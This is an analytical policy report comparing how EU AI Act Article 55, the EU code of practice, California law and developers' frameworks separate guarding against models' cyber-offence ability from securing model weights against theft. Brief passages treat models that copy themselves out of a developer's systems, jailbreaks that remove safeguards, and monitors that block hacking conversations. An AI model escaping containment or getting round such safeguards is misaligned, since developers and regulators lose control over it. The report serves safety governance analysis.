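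Article 15 resembles the model-security duty because both protect AI from attack. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as covering even the theft of model weights. But it regulates finished systems, while Article 55 regulates the models inside them. If a software firm builds its credit-scoring tool on a hosted frontier model, the firm is responsible for the tool under Article 15 and the model's developer is responsible for the model under Article 55. The firm may never have access to the model's weights. Article 15 doesn't require either company to measure how well its AI could attack other people's computers.

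Nolte and colleagues also found that the Act uses "cybersecurity" more narrowly than earlier EU law. Article 15 puts accidental faults under "robustness" and deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity", whereas the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 uses "cybersecurity" for both. The 2019 definition also includes protecting "other persons affected by cyberthreats". Even so, point (d) of Article 55 probably doesn't require developers to protect the hospital from their models, because it names only the model and its physical infrastructure as things they must protect. A lawyer might still cite the 2019 definition to argue that developers have this duty.

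Officials' presentations can blur the difference too. In *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a set of slides from the EU's AI Office, Jugel first warned that advanced models can exploit vulnerabilities and automate cyberattacks. A few slides later she described the Act as a "unified approach to safety and security" and said that a high-risk system without cybersecurity is by definition unsafe. Both statements are accurate, but the second doesn't address the threat described in the first. Making a credit-scoring tool very hard to hack doesn't make it any harder for a criminal to hack a hospital with a frontier model. Jugel did mention risk management for frontier models on a separate slide, so she seems to have condensed the material rather than made a mistake.

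### "Safety" and "security" in the code of practice

Article 55 doesn't explain what "adequate" protection is. The details are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice that the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, with input from developers and civil society.

Article 55 applies to companies whether or not they choose to sign the code. Signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard that the Commission has accepted for this purpose. A company that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it has some other adequate means of complying. Article 55 gives a "presumption of conformity" only to companies that follow a harmonised standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore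 slightly overstated signatories' position when it wrote in July 2025 that they would get this presumption.

The table shows where the Act and the code deal with each duty.

| | Cyber-offence duty | Model-security duty |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation in the Act | Article 55(1)(a) and (b) | Article 55(1)(d) |
| Main recital | 110 | 115 |
| Danger named in the code | "Cyber offence" (Appendix 1.4) | Unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft (Commitment 6) |
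| Main protections | Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) | Security mitigations (Commitment 6 and Appendix 4) |
| Entry in the report on each model | Measure 7.3, points 1 and 2 | Measure 7.3, point 3 |

The code defines safety and security mitigations by listing what belongs to each. In practice, safety mitigations limit what a model does or for whom, and security mitigations protect the model and its infrastructure. "Safety" therefore includes much of what a security professional would call cyber work. If a company assigns "the cyber parts" of the code to the team that guards its servers, that team might reasonably start with Commitment 6 and never reach the rules on attacks by the model.

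### What the code requires against attacks by models

Appendix 1.4 lists four "specified" systemic risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence means the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can contribute to this risk by making attacks much easier for people with little skill, or by making skilled attackers much more effective, for instance by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities.

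For each of these risks, a developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the likely attackers could. If criminals would connect the model to hacking tools and let it try many times, a test that only asks it written questions would be too weak.

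The developer must compare the results with "systemic risk tiers", levels of risk it defines in advance, based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. As in California, each company chooses its own levels. But under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must restrict, delay or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections, and assess the risks again.

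The protections against cyber offence are mainly the safety mitigations in Commitment 5. The code gives eight examples, and several would have been useful in the hospital case:

- The developer could filter the model's inputs and outputs, so that the request for ransomware, or the finished code, never gets through.
- It could train the model to refuse such requests or to give unhelpful answers.
- It could stage access, starting with vetted users and widening the group only as monitoring shows that this is safe.
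- It could offer tools that help others reduce the risk, which might include software that finds and fixes flaws in a hospital's network.

These measures must be robust enough against jailbreaks and further training meant to remove safeguards. They must also suit how the developer releases the model. An output filter may work well for a hosted model but does little for an open-weight one.

One of the code's recitals encourages developers to find targeted methods that reduce a risk while preserving beneficial abilities. Its example is from biology, but such methods would also help the hospital's security staff.

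### What the code requires against theft and tampering

Commitment 6 repeats the wording of Article 55(1)(d) almost exactly and adds the aim of keeping the systemic risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft at an acceptable level. Each signatory names the attackers it intends to keep out (its "Security Goal") and chooses protections to meet that goal. The commitment applies until the developer publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. Models less capable than at least one open-weight model are exempt.

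The added purpose raises a question that also came up in California: does a spy who steals the weights only to build a rival product create a systemic risk? He may not, and his theft would then fall outside the stated purpose of Commitment 6. Point (d) of Article 55 has no such limit, and the code can't narrow the Act. The distinction may make little difference in practice, since a developer rarely knows why someone wants its weights and would use the same security measures against any thief.

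Appendix 4 lists the security measures in five groups. The first is general office security, including multi-factor login, email filters against phishing, and prompt software updates. The code makes this part of protecting the model, whereas Section 1 treated it as a separate subject.

The next group protects unreleased weights directly. A developer must keep a registry of every device and location that holds a copy, and an alert must go off if someone copies the weights to a device the developer doesn't manage. The developer must also encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into memory that doesn't retain them. Where appropriate, it should also use confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data while a processor is working on it.

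A third group covers the software and people that can access the weights while the model is running. The developer must explicitly authorise each of them and review the list at least every six months. The developer can also limit how fast data leaves a system. This works well against theft because a large model's weights are an enormous file, which would take a long time to leak at a limited speed.

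To guard against the bribed engineer, the code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased weights, and for staff training in how to recognise and report insider threats. The same group of measures requires developers to check their training data for signs of tampering and to run models in isolated environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. The last group is meant to ensure that the other protections work, with measures such as attempted break-ins, integrity tests for staff and a security team that responds to alarms.

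The code is much more specific about security than about safety. Its safety mitigations are only examples, so a developer that uses other suitable methods doesn't have to explain why it skipped output filters. The security measures named in Appendix 4 are defaults, and a developer that departs from one must put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the substitution in its report to the AI Office. The developer that relied on passwords and annual training could comply with California's law, but if it had signed the code, it would clearly fall short of its security commitments.

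A likely reason for the difference is that companies have decades of experience with encryption and access control, while methods for stopping a model from helping criminals are new and change quickly. A detailed list of filters might be out of date within a year.

The code has stricter rules on outside checks for safety than for security. Independent evaluators must test a model for each systemic risk, including cyber offence, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer can't find anyone qualified. The code requires outside security reviews only where a developer's own expertise is inadequate. A company with a strong security team could therefore have outsiders test its model's hacking ability without ever having them examine how it stores the weights.

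The code uses some of the same terms for both duties. Red-teaming is one of its methods for evaluating a model and, in Appendix 4, a way to find gaps in the company's network. The code recommends bug bounties both for monitoring a model after release and for testing public-facing software. The surrounding text makes clear which purpose a bounty serves, whereas this was hard to tell in the White House commitments of 2023.

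### Where the texts join the two duties

The European Commission's *Recital 115* is the most confusing passage. It links cybersecurity protection to systemic risks from "malicious use or attacks", then lists what developers should consider: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, "circumvention of safety measures", cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft.

The reference to malicious use makes sense if it means that a thief might use a stolen copy to attack others. On that reading the link is deliberate, because protecting the weights prevents some later attacks. "Circumvention of safety measures" is harder to place. It could describe a thief who trains the refusals out of a stolen copy, which good weight security would prevent by stopping the theft. But it could equally describe a customer who jailbreaks a hosted model, and the controls that the recital suggests, such as securing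 weights and servers and restricting physical access, wouldn't stop him. So the drafters seem to have confused the two duties here, or at least not to have sorted their list.

The code covers jailbreaking in its rules on how robust safety mitigations must be (Measure 5.1) and how developers must test them (Appendix 3.3). Commitment 6 covers unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft, but not circumvention. This doesn't settle the question for every lawyer, since a voluntary code can't amend the Act, and Nolte and colleagues thought that jailbreaks fit more closely with cybersecurity than with robustness.

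Most of the links between the two duties in the code itself look intentional, although one category in its incident-reporting rules groups the theft of weights with cyberattacks. The clearest example is Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk. It puts offensive cyber capability first among the model capabilities, and a later part lists vulnerability to theft and "lack of appropriate infrastructure security", along with how a developer releases its model and how easily someone can remove its guardrails.

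The code defines a source as a factor that may give rise to a systemic risk "alone or in combination with other factors", so listing these items together does not make weak server security a kind of hacking risk. Weak security and hacking ability do combine, since a model that hacks well is more dangerous if it is easy to steal. Theft isn't one of the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4, but it can lead to some of them. The developer has to consider both factors when it estimates the risk of cyber offence, even though it will control them by different means.

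Measure 1.2 is looser. If a developer finds that a model's systemic risks are unacceptable, it must implement "safety and/or security mitigations" and assess the risks again. The second assessment should reveal whether the developer chose the wrong kind of mitigation, though "and/or" alone might suggest that either kind would do for any problem. Suppose tests show that customers can easily get working ransomware from the model, and the developer responds only by encrypting the weights more strongly. Customers can still get the ransomware, so the second assessment should give the same result as the first, and under Measure 4.2 the developer still couldn't proceed.

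The phrase "and/or" therefore sensibly lets a developer match the remedy to the problem. If the main danger is that a foreign intelligence service will steal the model, the developer needs stronger security, because better filters would not prevent the theft. But a developer cannot use the phrase to avoid Commitment 6 altogether, since the basic security measures apply whether or not an assessment has found an unacceptable risk.

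Testing also connects the two duties. To measure a model's hacking ability properly, evaluators need unusually deep access to it, including, where available, a version with the fewest safeguards. That version would be valuable to a thief. The code therefore requires developers to take account of the risks to model security and protect the model during the tests, and outside evaluators must have suitable information security. President Trump's order of June 2026 addressed the same problem by calling for security conditions on the government's access to models.

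The European Commission's chapter also combines the two duties in its rules on company management. Under Commitment 8, a signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking its work on systemic risk, which includes both safety and security mitigations. One of its examples of a suitable executive is a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework". Combining the duties seems reasonable for a senior manager, who has to divide the budget between measures such as filters and guards. It would be a problem only if the company assumed that the same specialists could do both jobs.

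### Changes up to December 2026

The rules on the two duties have changed little since the code appeared, but the surrounding law has changed. In July 2026 the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 15, to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delayed technical standards as one reason.

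Article 55's obligations kept their original start date of August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The frontier developer must therefore already protect its model, while the firm that makes the credit-scoring tool has until December 2, 2027, to meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15.

No harmonised standard for Article 55 seems to have replaced the code. In December 2026, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* still described two options, signing the code or complying with its chapters in another way. The code's chairs had asked the Commission to plan regular reviews, perhaps every two years, so that developers would know when to expect changes. The signatories' joint taskforce discussed the Safety and Security chapter on July 17, 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce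 meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, but no revised text appears to have followed by December.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, interprets Commitment 8 of the code and includes a checklist for assigning responsibilities within a company. It does not change the division between Commitments 5 and 6. Regulators have also kept to that division in their questions, at least in wording. After the AI incidents of 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their "risk assessment, security and safety practices", Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

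The Commission has done more about attacks by models than about theft. Its action plan on cybersecurity and AI will fund an EU capacity "to evaluate advanced AI models for cybersecurity", which should start work in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. The phrase could refer to either duty, but it presumably means testing how well models can hack, since the stated purpose is to strengthen outside assessments of AI capabilities and risks. The plan also provides for a European blueprint on giving public bodies and companies structured access to advanced models for cybersecurity. Like the staged access in Commitment 5, this could let the hospital's defenders use a powerful model before the developer opens it to everyone.

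## Does a dangerous capability turn the two duties into one?

The better a model is at hacking, the more damage its theft could cause. This is the best reason for treating the two duties together, and the EU's code of practice already applies this reasoning in setting how well a developer should guard its weights. But neither duty can replace the other, because measures that stop a thief do very little to stop a customer from using the model for attacks, and vice versa.

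### From a stolen model to a cyberattack

A thief like the foreign officer in section 1 runs the model without the developer's filters and can train away its refusals, so he can use everything the model is able to do for an attacker without safeguards. The possible harm from a theft therefore grows with the model's hacking ability, and a developer that measures this ability also learns something about how much security it needs.

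*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors at the research organisation RAND (2024), sets out the argument in detail by comparing the cost of building a model with the cost of misusing a stolen one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than a cent per hundred words of text. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (its structure before training), but might be able to infer it from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability", since the thief can use and adapt the model without doing any research.

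Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI regulation in 2024, pointed out that governments also lose control of a hosted model when its weights spread, because they exercise that control by regulating the company that runs it. A regulator can order a developer to restrict its service, but the order has no effect on a copy held by a foreign intelligence agency.

Convergence Analysis and RAND disagreed about how much developers would do to improve security without being forced. Convergence Analysis thought legislation was unlikely to change developers' security much, because they already had strong commercial reasons to protect their models. RAND expected adequate security to take much more investment than companies were on course to make.

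A model's hacking ability makes the security of its weights a public concern, partly because commercial incentives may not be enough to protect them. A company has good reason to spend as much on security as the weights are worth to it. But if a stolen copy could help someone shut down hospitals, other people might lose far more than the company would, and the company has less reason to consider their losses.

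### Measure 6.1 of the EU code

The code applies this reasoning through a developer's Security Goal, its list of attackers to keep out. Measure 6.1 requires the developer to consider at least the "current and expected capabilities" of its models when setting this goal. Measure 6.2 lets it introduce the required protections in stages as its models become more capable.

The word "expected" matters because strong security takes a long time to build. RAND thought some of the more demanding measures might take years, so a developer that waits for the results of its hacking tests may be too late. Security mistakes are also harder to correct than a weak filter, because a developer can replace a filter the next day but can't recall a stolen copy of the model.

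The Security Goal must cover at least two kinds of attacker. The European Commission's text defines "non-state external threats" as operations comparable to those of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. "Insider threats" include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that copy themselves out of its systems. Foreign states aren't named, though they could be among the "other expected threat actors" that the goal must also cover. The developer in section 1 therefore has to plan for the bribed engineer, but it has to plan for the foreign officer's other methods only if it expects a state to try to steal its model. That possibility becomes harder to rule out as the model becomes more capable.

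Measure 6.1 links the two duties only loosely. "Capabilities" covers more than hacking, so a model that is bad at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would also need a higher security goal. The measure also has no scale for converting a hacking test score into a required level of security. And while a more dangerous model needs better security, nothing in the measure lets a developer with excellent security relax its safeguards against misuse.

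### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's report offers a scale that developers can use to set such a goal. It sorts attackers by their resources into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and matches each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should stop it. Each level includes the protections of all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | One protection it adds |
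|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money but real access | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult |
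| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

To build the scale, RAND's team listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to seizing the building by military force. Experts rated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. The team then generally placed each protection at the lowest level where the attack it guards against becomes feasible. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but much less about the top ones. Some thought SL3 protections would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could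 yet achieve SL5.

The code's definition of non-state external threats is almost the same as RAND's description of the outsiders in OC3, a class that also covers insiders. Both definitions include ten professionals and a budget of one million. A developer that translated the code's minimum goal into RAND's terms would therefore probably aim for SL3. But the code doesn't adopt RAND's levels. It requires developers to tell the AI Office how far their security measures align with recognised standards, and mentions the RAND report only as an example of guidance there. Its list of measures doesn't match any one level either. For instance, the list includes confidential computing "as appropriate", but RAND doesn't introduce that measure until SL4.

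The scale ranks only the strength of attackers, and RAND wrote that the levels do not by themselves imply what security a model requires. Somebody else has to decide that a model with a certain hacking ability needs SL3 or SL4. Developers mostly make that decision through the capability thresholds in their own frameworks.

Later guidance has kept RAND's scale and applied it to other things. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind a model, which can leak in a short conversation. They now label weight security and insight security separately, and suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. They also let companies decide which insights deserve protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is named after the scale's top level and sets out requirements for AI systems that could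 plausibly withstand the most capable states.

### What each protection leaves open

RAND's report explicitly excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs, the connections through which customers' software sends requests to a hosted model. A developer could therefore meet every requirement of SL5 while the criminal from section 1 used an ordinary account to attack the hospital. The report also excludes the protection of a model's integrity, so a high security level does not prove that a developer can prevent tampering, though many of the same controls would help.

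Tests for one duty are also poor evidence about the other. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most companies' thresholds for cyber risk are based on whether a model can significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. A high score on tests of these abilities is a good reason to want strong security for the model, but it is not evidence that the developer has it.

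The next table shows one consequence of each combination of strong and weak protection.

| | Strong model security | Weak model security |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong safeguards against misuse** | An attacker has to find a rare gap in one or the other | The criminal's account is useless to him, but a thief gets a copy without filters |
| **Weak safeguards against misuse** | The hospital loses its records while the weights stay safely encrypted | The criminal needs only an account, and suspending it won't stop anyone who already has a copy |

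A rough calculation shows how the protections interact. Let *D* be the damage that a model could help an attacker do, *c* the chance that a customer gets that help, *t* the chance of a theft, and *a* the chance that the thief (or someone he passes the model to) uses it for an attack. If the two routes are independent and would cause equal damage, the expected damage is:

*D* × (*c* + *t* × *a*)

Greater hacking ability raises *D*, which affects both routes. Better filters lower *c*, and better security lowers *t*. If *c* is 20%, *t* is 5% and *a* is 50%, the sum in brackets is 22.5%. Perfect security would reduce it only to 20%, because criminals could still open an account instead of stealing the model.

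If the developer improves its filters until *c* is 1%, the total falls to 3.5%, and theft accounts for more than two-thirds of it. These numbers are invented, and the formula probably understates the danger from theft, since a thief faces no monitoring and can run as many copies as their computers allow. The example supports managing the duties together, because a developer that looks at only one of them won't know where its next dollar would do the most good, though it still has to spend that dollar on one kind of protection or the other.

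### Does the link hold for the likely thief?

One weakness in the argument from theft to attack is that it depends on who steals the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies' thresholds mostly concern help for people with little skill, and generally don't cover highly skilled, well-resourced groups. But a group that can get past good security is likely to be skilled already. An intelligence agency with a thousand specialists may gain much less from a stolen model than the criminal would, and a test of how much the model helps beginners won't measure the agency's gain.

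This weakens the link but doesn't remove it. Expert attackers could still use a capable model to attack many more targets at once. A stolen copy may also spread beyond the thief, and a public leak would give beginners access to the model too. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### Models that anyone can download

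Open-weight models show most clearly that the duties can come apart. Once a developer has published the weights there is nothing left to steal, and RAND saw no value in securing particular copies after that. The EU code's security commitment also ends at that point. Yet the model can hack exactly as well as it could the day before. The developer has fewer ways to prevent this than before, since the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, found that open weights make it harder to monitor use and misuse than access through an API or a website does. The cyber-offence problem is therefore at its hardest when the model-security problem has disappeared. (Which legal duties still apply to such models is a question of scope.)

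The same case also supports the argument for treating the duties together. If a model is too dangerous for a thief to have, it is hard to see why the developer should give it to everyone. RAND similarly wrote that the decision to publish a model's weights should depend partly on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to them.

The code sensibly divides this problem between the two duties. Its examples of safety mitigations include limiting access to vetted users and "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". Deciding to keep the weights private is therefore part of preventing misuse, and protecting them from theft is part of model security. Keeping the weights private may not prevent much misuse if they are stolen.

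### Where the controls overlap

The two duties are causally linked, and that link holds despite the doubts about who the thief is. Their controls are mostly separate, though a few serve both duties.

RAND's SL3 includes monitoring customers' queries and blocking those that look malicious, because a customer might try to steal the model. In model distillation, for example, someone trains a new model to imitate a hosted one by collecting a large number of its answers, without ever touching the stored weights. The developer could use the same query logs to catch both this person and a criminal who wants ransomware, but it would be looking for different things. Someone distilling the model might send an enormous number of harmless questions, while the criminal might send a few dozen about one hospital's remote-login software. A system that is good at spotting one could easily miss the other.

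The more serious exception is a model that steals itself, which the EU code lists among insider threats. The model is then the attacker, so the better it is at hacking, the harder it is for the developer to contain. If a test shows that a model can break out of an environment much like the one where the developer runs it, the test has both measured a dangerous capability and found a hole in the developer's security. But such a test doesn't show which of the developer's employees could steal a copy of the model.

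## How do developers' own frameworks handle the two duties?

Developers' documents keep the two duties fairly separate, mostly describing models' hacking ability and the security of their weights in different places. A section on protecting weights clearly falls under the clause on weights in both California and EU law. It is harder to tell which law a passage on hacking ability addresses, because developers define dangerous ability in their own terms, which often match neither legal definition. They also use "security" to mean preventing theft, keeping a model contained, and sometimes keeping customers from misusing it.

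In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Its list of shared elements has separate entries for "Model Weight Security" (measures to keep unauthorised people away from the weights) and "Model Deployment Mitigations" (limits on the model and on access to it). METR describes a capability threshold as a point that requires "new mitigations", so a reader can't tell from the term alone which kind will follow.

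Some of these policies have changed since METR compared them. For example, METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

### How the industry manages cyber risk

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report is the industry's joint account of how to manage the risk of attacks by models. Under its approach, a developer first lists who might attack, what they would want, and each step they would have to take. The developer then looks for the bottlenecks, the steps that currently stop most attackers, and tests whether the model makes those steps much easier. The criminal in the hospital case could probably have picked a target without help, but not written the code to exploit a flaw. The developer would therefore learn more from testing the model on writing exploits than from quizzing it on computer security.

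Developers often run such tests before adding safeguards, to find the most a model can do, and again afterwards, to see how much the safeguards reduce this. They often repeat the tests close to release, in case later training has changed the results. The results without safeguards also give a rough idea of what a thief could do with the model, although the Forum doesn't use them for that purpose.

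The companies' thresholds leave a lot to judgement. Several refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help for attackers, and the Forum acknowledges that each developer has to decide how much help that is. Some refer to targets with state-of-the-art defences, although there is little agreement on what those are. Developers also give their models different hacking tools during tests, so a regulator can't easily compare scores across companies.

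The Forum's safeguards range from training a model to refuse requests to sharing information with defenders. It also describes their drawbacks: monitoring can intrude on users' privacy or flag harmless research, and staged release can shut out small organisations, quite possibly including rural hospitals, that don't have the staff to meet strict vetting requirements.

### Anthropic's compliance framework and system card

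Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail such plans. Anthropic's announcement treats cyber offence and the protection of model weights as different subjects. It lists cyber offence among the risks that the framework assesses and mitigates, then adds: "It also covers how we protect model weights and respond to safety incidents."

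Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, says the framework serves both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.) The card also describes the framework's two tiers of cyber-offence risk. In Tier 1, a model can give meaningful technical help with attacks that use known methods, but large operations still depend on people. In Tier 2, a model can carry out whole operations by itself, develop new offensive techniques, and adapt to keep its hold on a target.

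The hospital's attacker would need only a Tier 1 model. The EU code covers that kind of help if it enables attacks on a large enough scale, but California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes it because a person directs the attack. Only Tier 2 clearly describes the unsupervised attacks in California's definition. Using one scale for both laws is convenient for Anthropic, but its description of the tiers cites no clause of either law, so readers have to work out which tier matters under each law.

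Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but wrote that the model was getting closer to Tier 2. In one test, the model turned known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts. Mozilla had already patched those flaws in a later version, so this result is consistent with Tier 1. In another test, the model got no hints about the flaws in its targets and took over a program's execution on 17 of roughly 830 starting points. Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability", but deciding between the tiers evidently takes some judgement.

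Anthropic wrote that the tiers determine "which mitigations we need to develop prior to releasing a model for broad use". In this passage, Anthropic links reaching a tier to safeguards against misuse and doesn't mention the security of the weights. It chose to add safeguards to this model even though the model was still in the lower tier.

The two products have identical weights and differ mainly in those safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the public. A lightweight monitor reads its internal activity and passes anything related to hacking to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. When a conversation is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

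Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives its customers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. But Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so a thief who copied them would get the full ability of Mythos 5.1, whichever product the thief had targeted. Anthropic therefore has two products to consider under the cyber-offence duty but only one set of weights to protect under the model-security duty.

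The system card is more than 200 pages long and has a chapter on cyber but none on weight security. This is consistent with California's rules for such reports, which have no separate entry for weight security.

### Anthropic's voluntary policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, is a separate, voluntary document. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and a footnote leaves SB 53's definition to "separate compliance frameworks". This better-known policy is therefore the wrong document for checking Anthropic's compliance with SB 53.

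None of the policy's four thresholds is for cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and the last concerns automated research. But in its treatment of weapons, the policy clearly separates preventing misuse from protecting the model. If a model could help people with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that small groups won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Restrictions on the model's behaviour and quick detection of misuse address the risk from product use, and precautions against opportunistic theft address the risk from stolen weights.

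Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons or fully automate the work of large research teams. But it wrote that it could not commit to following this recommendation alone. For the weapons thresholds, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its "ASL-3" package, introduced in 2025, which combines safeguards against misuse with security controls.

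The lack of a cyber threshold affects the two duties differently. Securing the weights protects all of the model's capabilities, so the security Anthropic adopted because of biological weapons also protects the model's hacking skills from theft. Misuse safeguards are much narrower, so a filter that blocks questions about biological viruses doesn't block requests for ransomware. A company that planned its safeguards from this policy alone could miss the hospital's attacker. Anthropic covers him through its compliance framework instead.

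In May 2025, Anthropic excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. This limit bears on the foreign officer's scheme, because an engineer bribed by a foreign intelligence service is a state-compromised insider. The minimum goal in the EU code includes insider threats, so the compliance framework probably has to address some people whom the voluntary standard excluded.

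### Five developers compared

The next table compares Anthropic's tiers with the cyber thresholds of four other developers, which the Frontier Model Forum compiled as of January 2026. The weight security entries for those four rely on METR's list of shared elements. The last column is an inference from the wording of the thresholds and the laws.

| Developer and framework | Dangerous hacking ability | Weight security | What reaching the threshold leads to | Closest legal match for the cyber threshold |
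|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Tier 1: helps people attack with known methods. Tier 2: carries out new kinds of attack alone | Separate subject in the same framework | Misuse safeguards before broad release | Tier 1: EU code. Tier 2: EU code and California |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (under revision since August 2026) | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: attacks hardened targets with little or no human direction | Separate element | For GPT-6 Astra, stricter internal controls and limits on access | High: EU code, and California if nobody supervises the attack. Critical: both |
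| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Separate element | More assessment or safeguards, of no specified kind | EU code |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Breaks into a well-protected company network automatically; finds and exploits critical flaws before defenders can patch them; enables fraud on a large scale | Separate element | More assessment or safeguards, of no specified kind | EU code and California for the first two |
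| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | High: helps less skilled people with highly disruptive attacks. Critical: also lets expert groups use new strategies against hardened targets | Separate element | More assessment or safeguards, of no specified kind | EU code |

Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's thresholds mostly measure help for human attackers, which the EU code covers but California's SB 53 largely doesn't. A company could therefore have a sensible cyber threshold that largely misses the unsupervised attacks SB 53 covers. Meta's first two outcomes are closer to California's definition because they concern automated attacks. Meta's third outcome, mass fraud, is only loosely "cyber", since a scammer can take someone's money without breaking into a computer.

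Microsoft's Critical level is unusual because it covers what a model could do for a well-resourced expert group, the kind of attacker most likely to steal a well-protected model. Amazon's threshold, also in the Forum's list, concerns a moderately skilled person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. The company would learn much less from it about how a foreign intelligence agency might use a stolen copy.

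Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into formal rules.

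### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because OpenAI responded to one cyber threshold with several different measures. Under version 2 of its framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't meet strengthened security requirements (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On September 1, it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

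The September restriction protected other people by keeping the hospital's attacker from getting Astra's best hacking help through an ordinary account. It would not have helped if a foreign officer had bribed an OpenAI engineer that month for the model's weights, because the weights still contained the advanced abilities.

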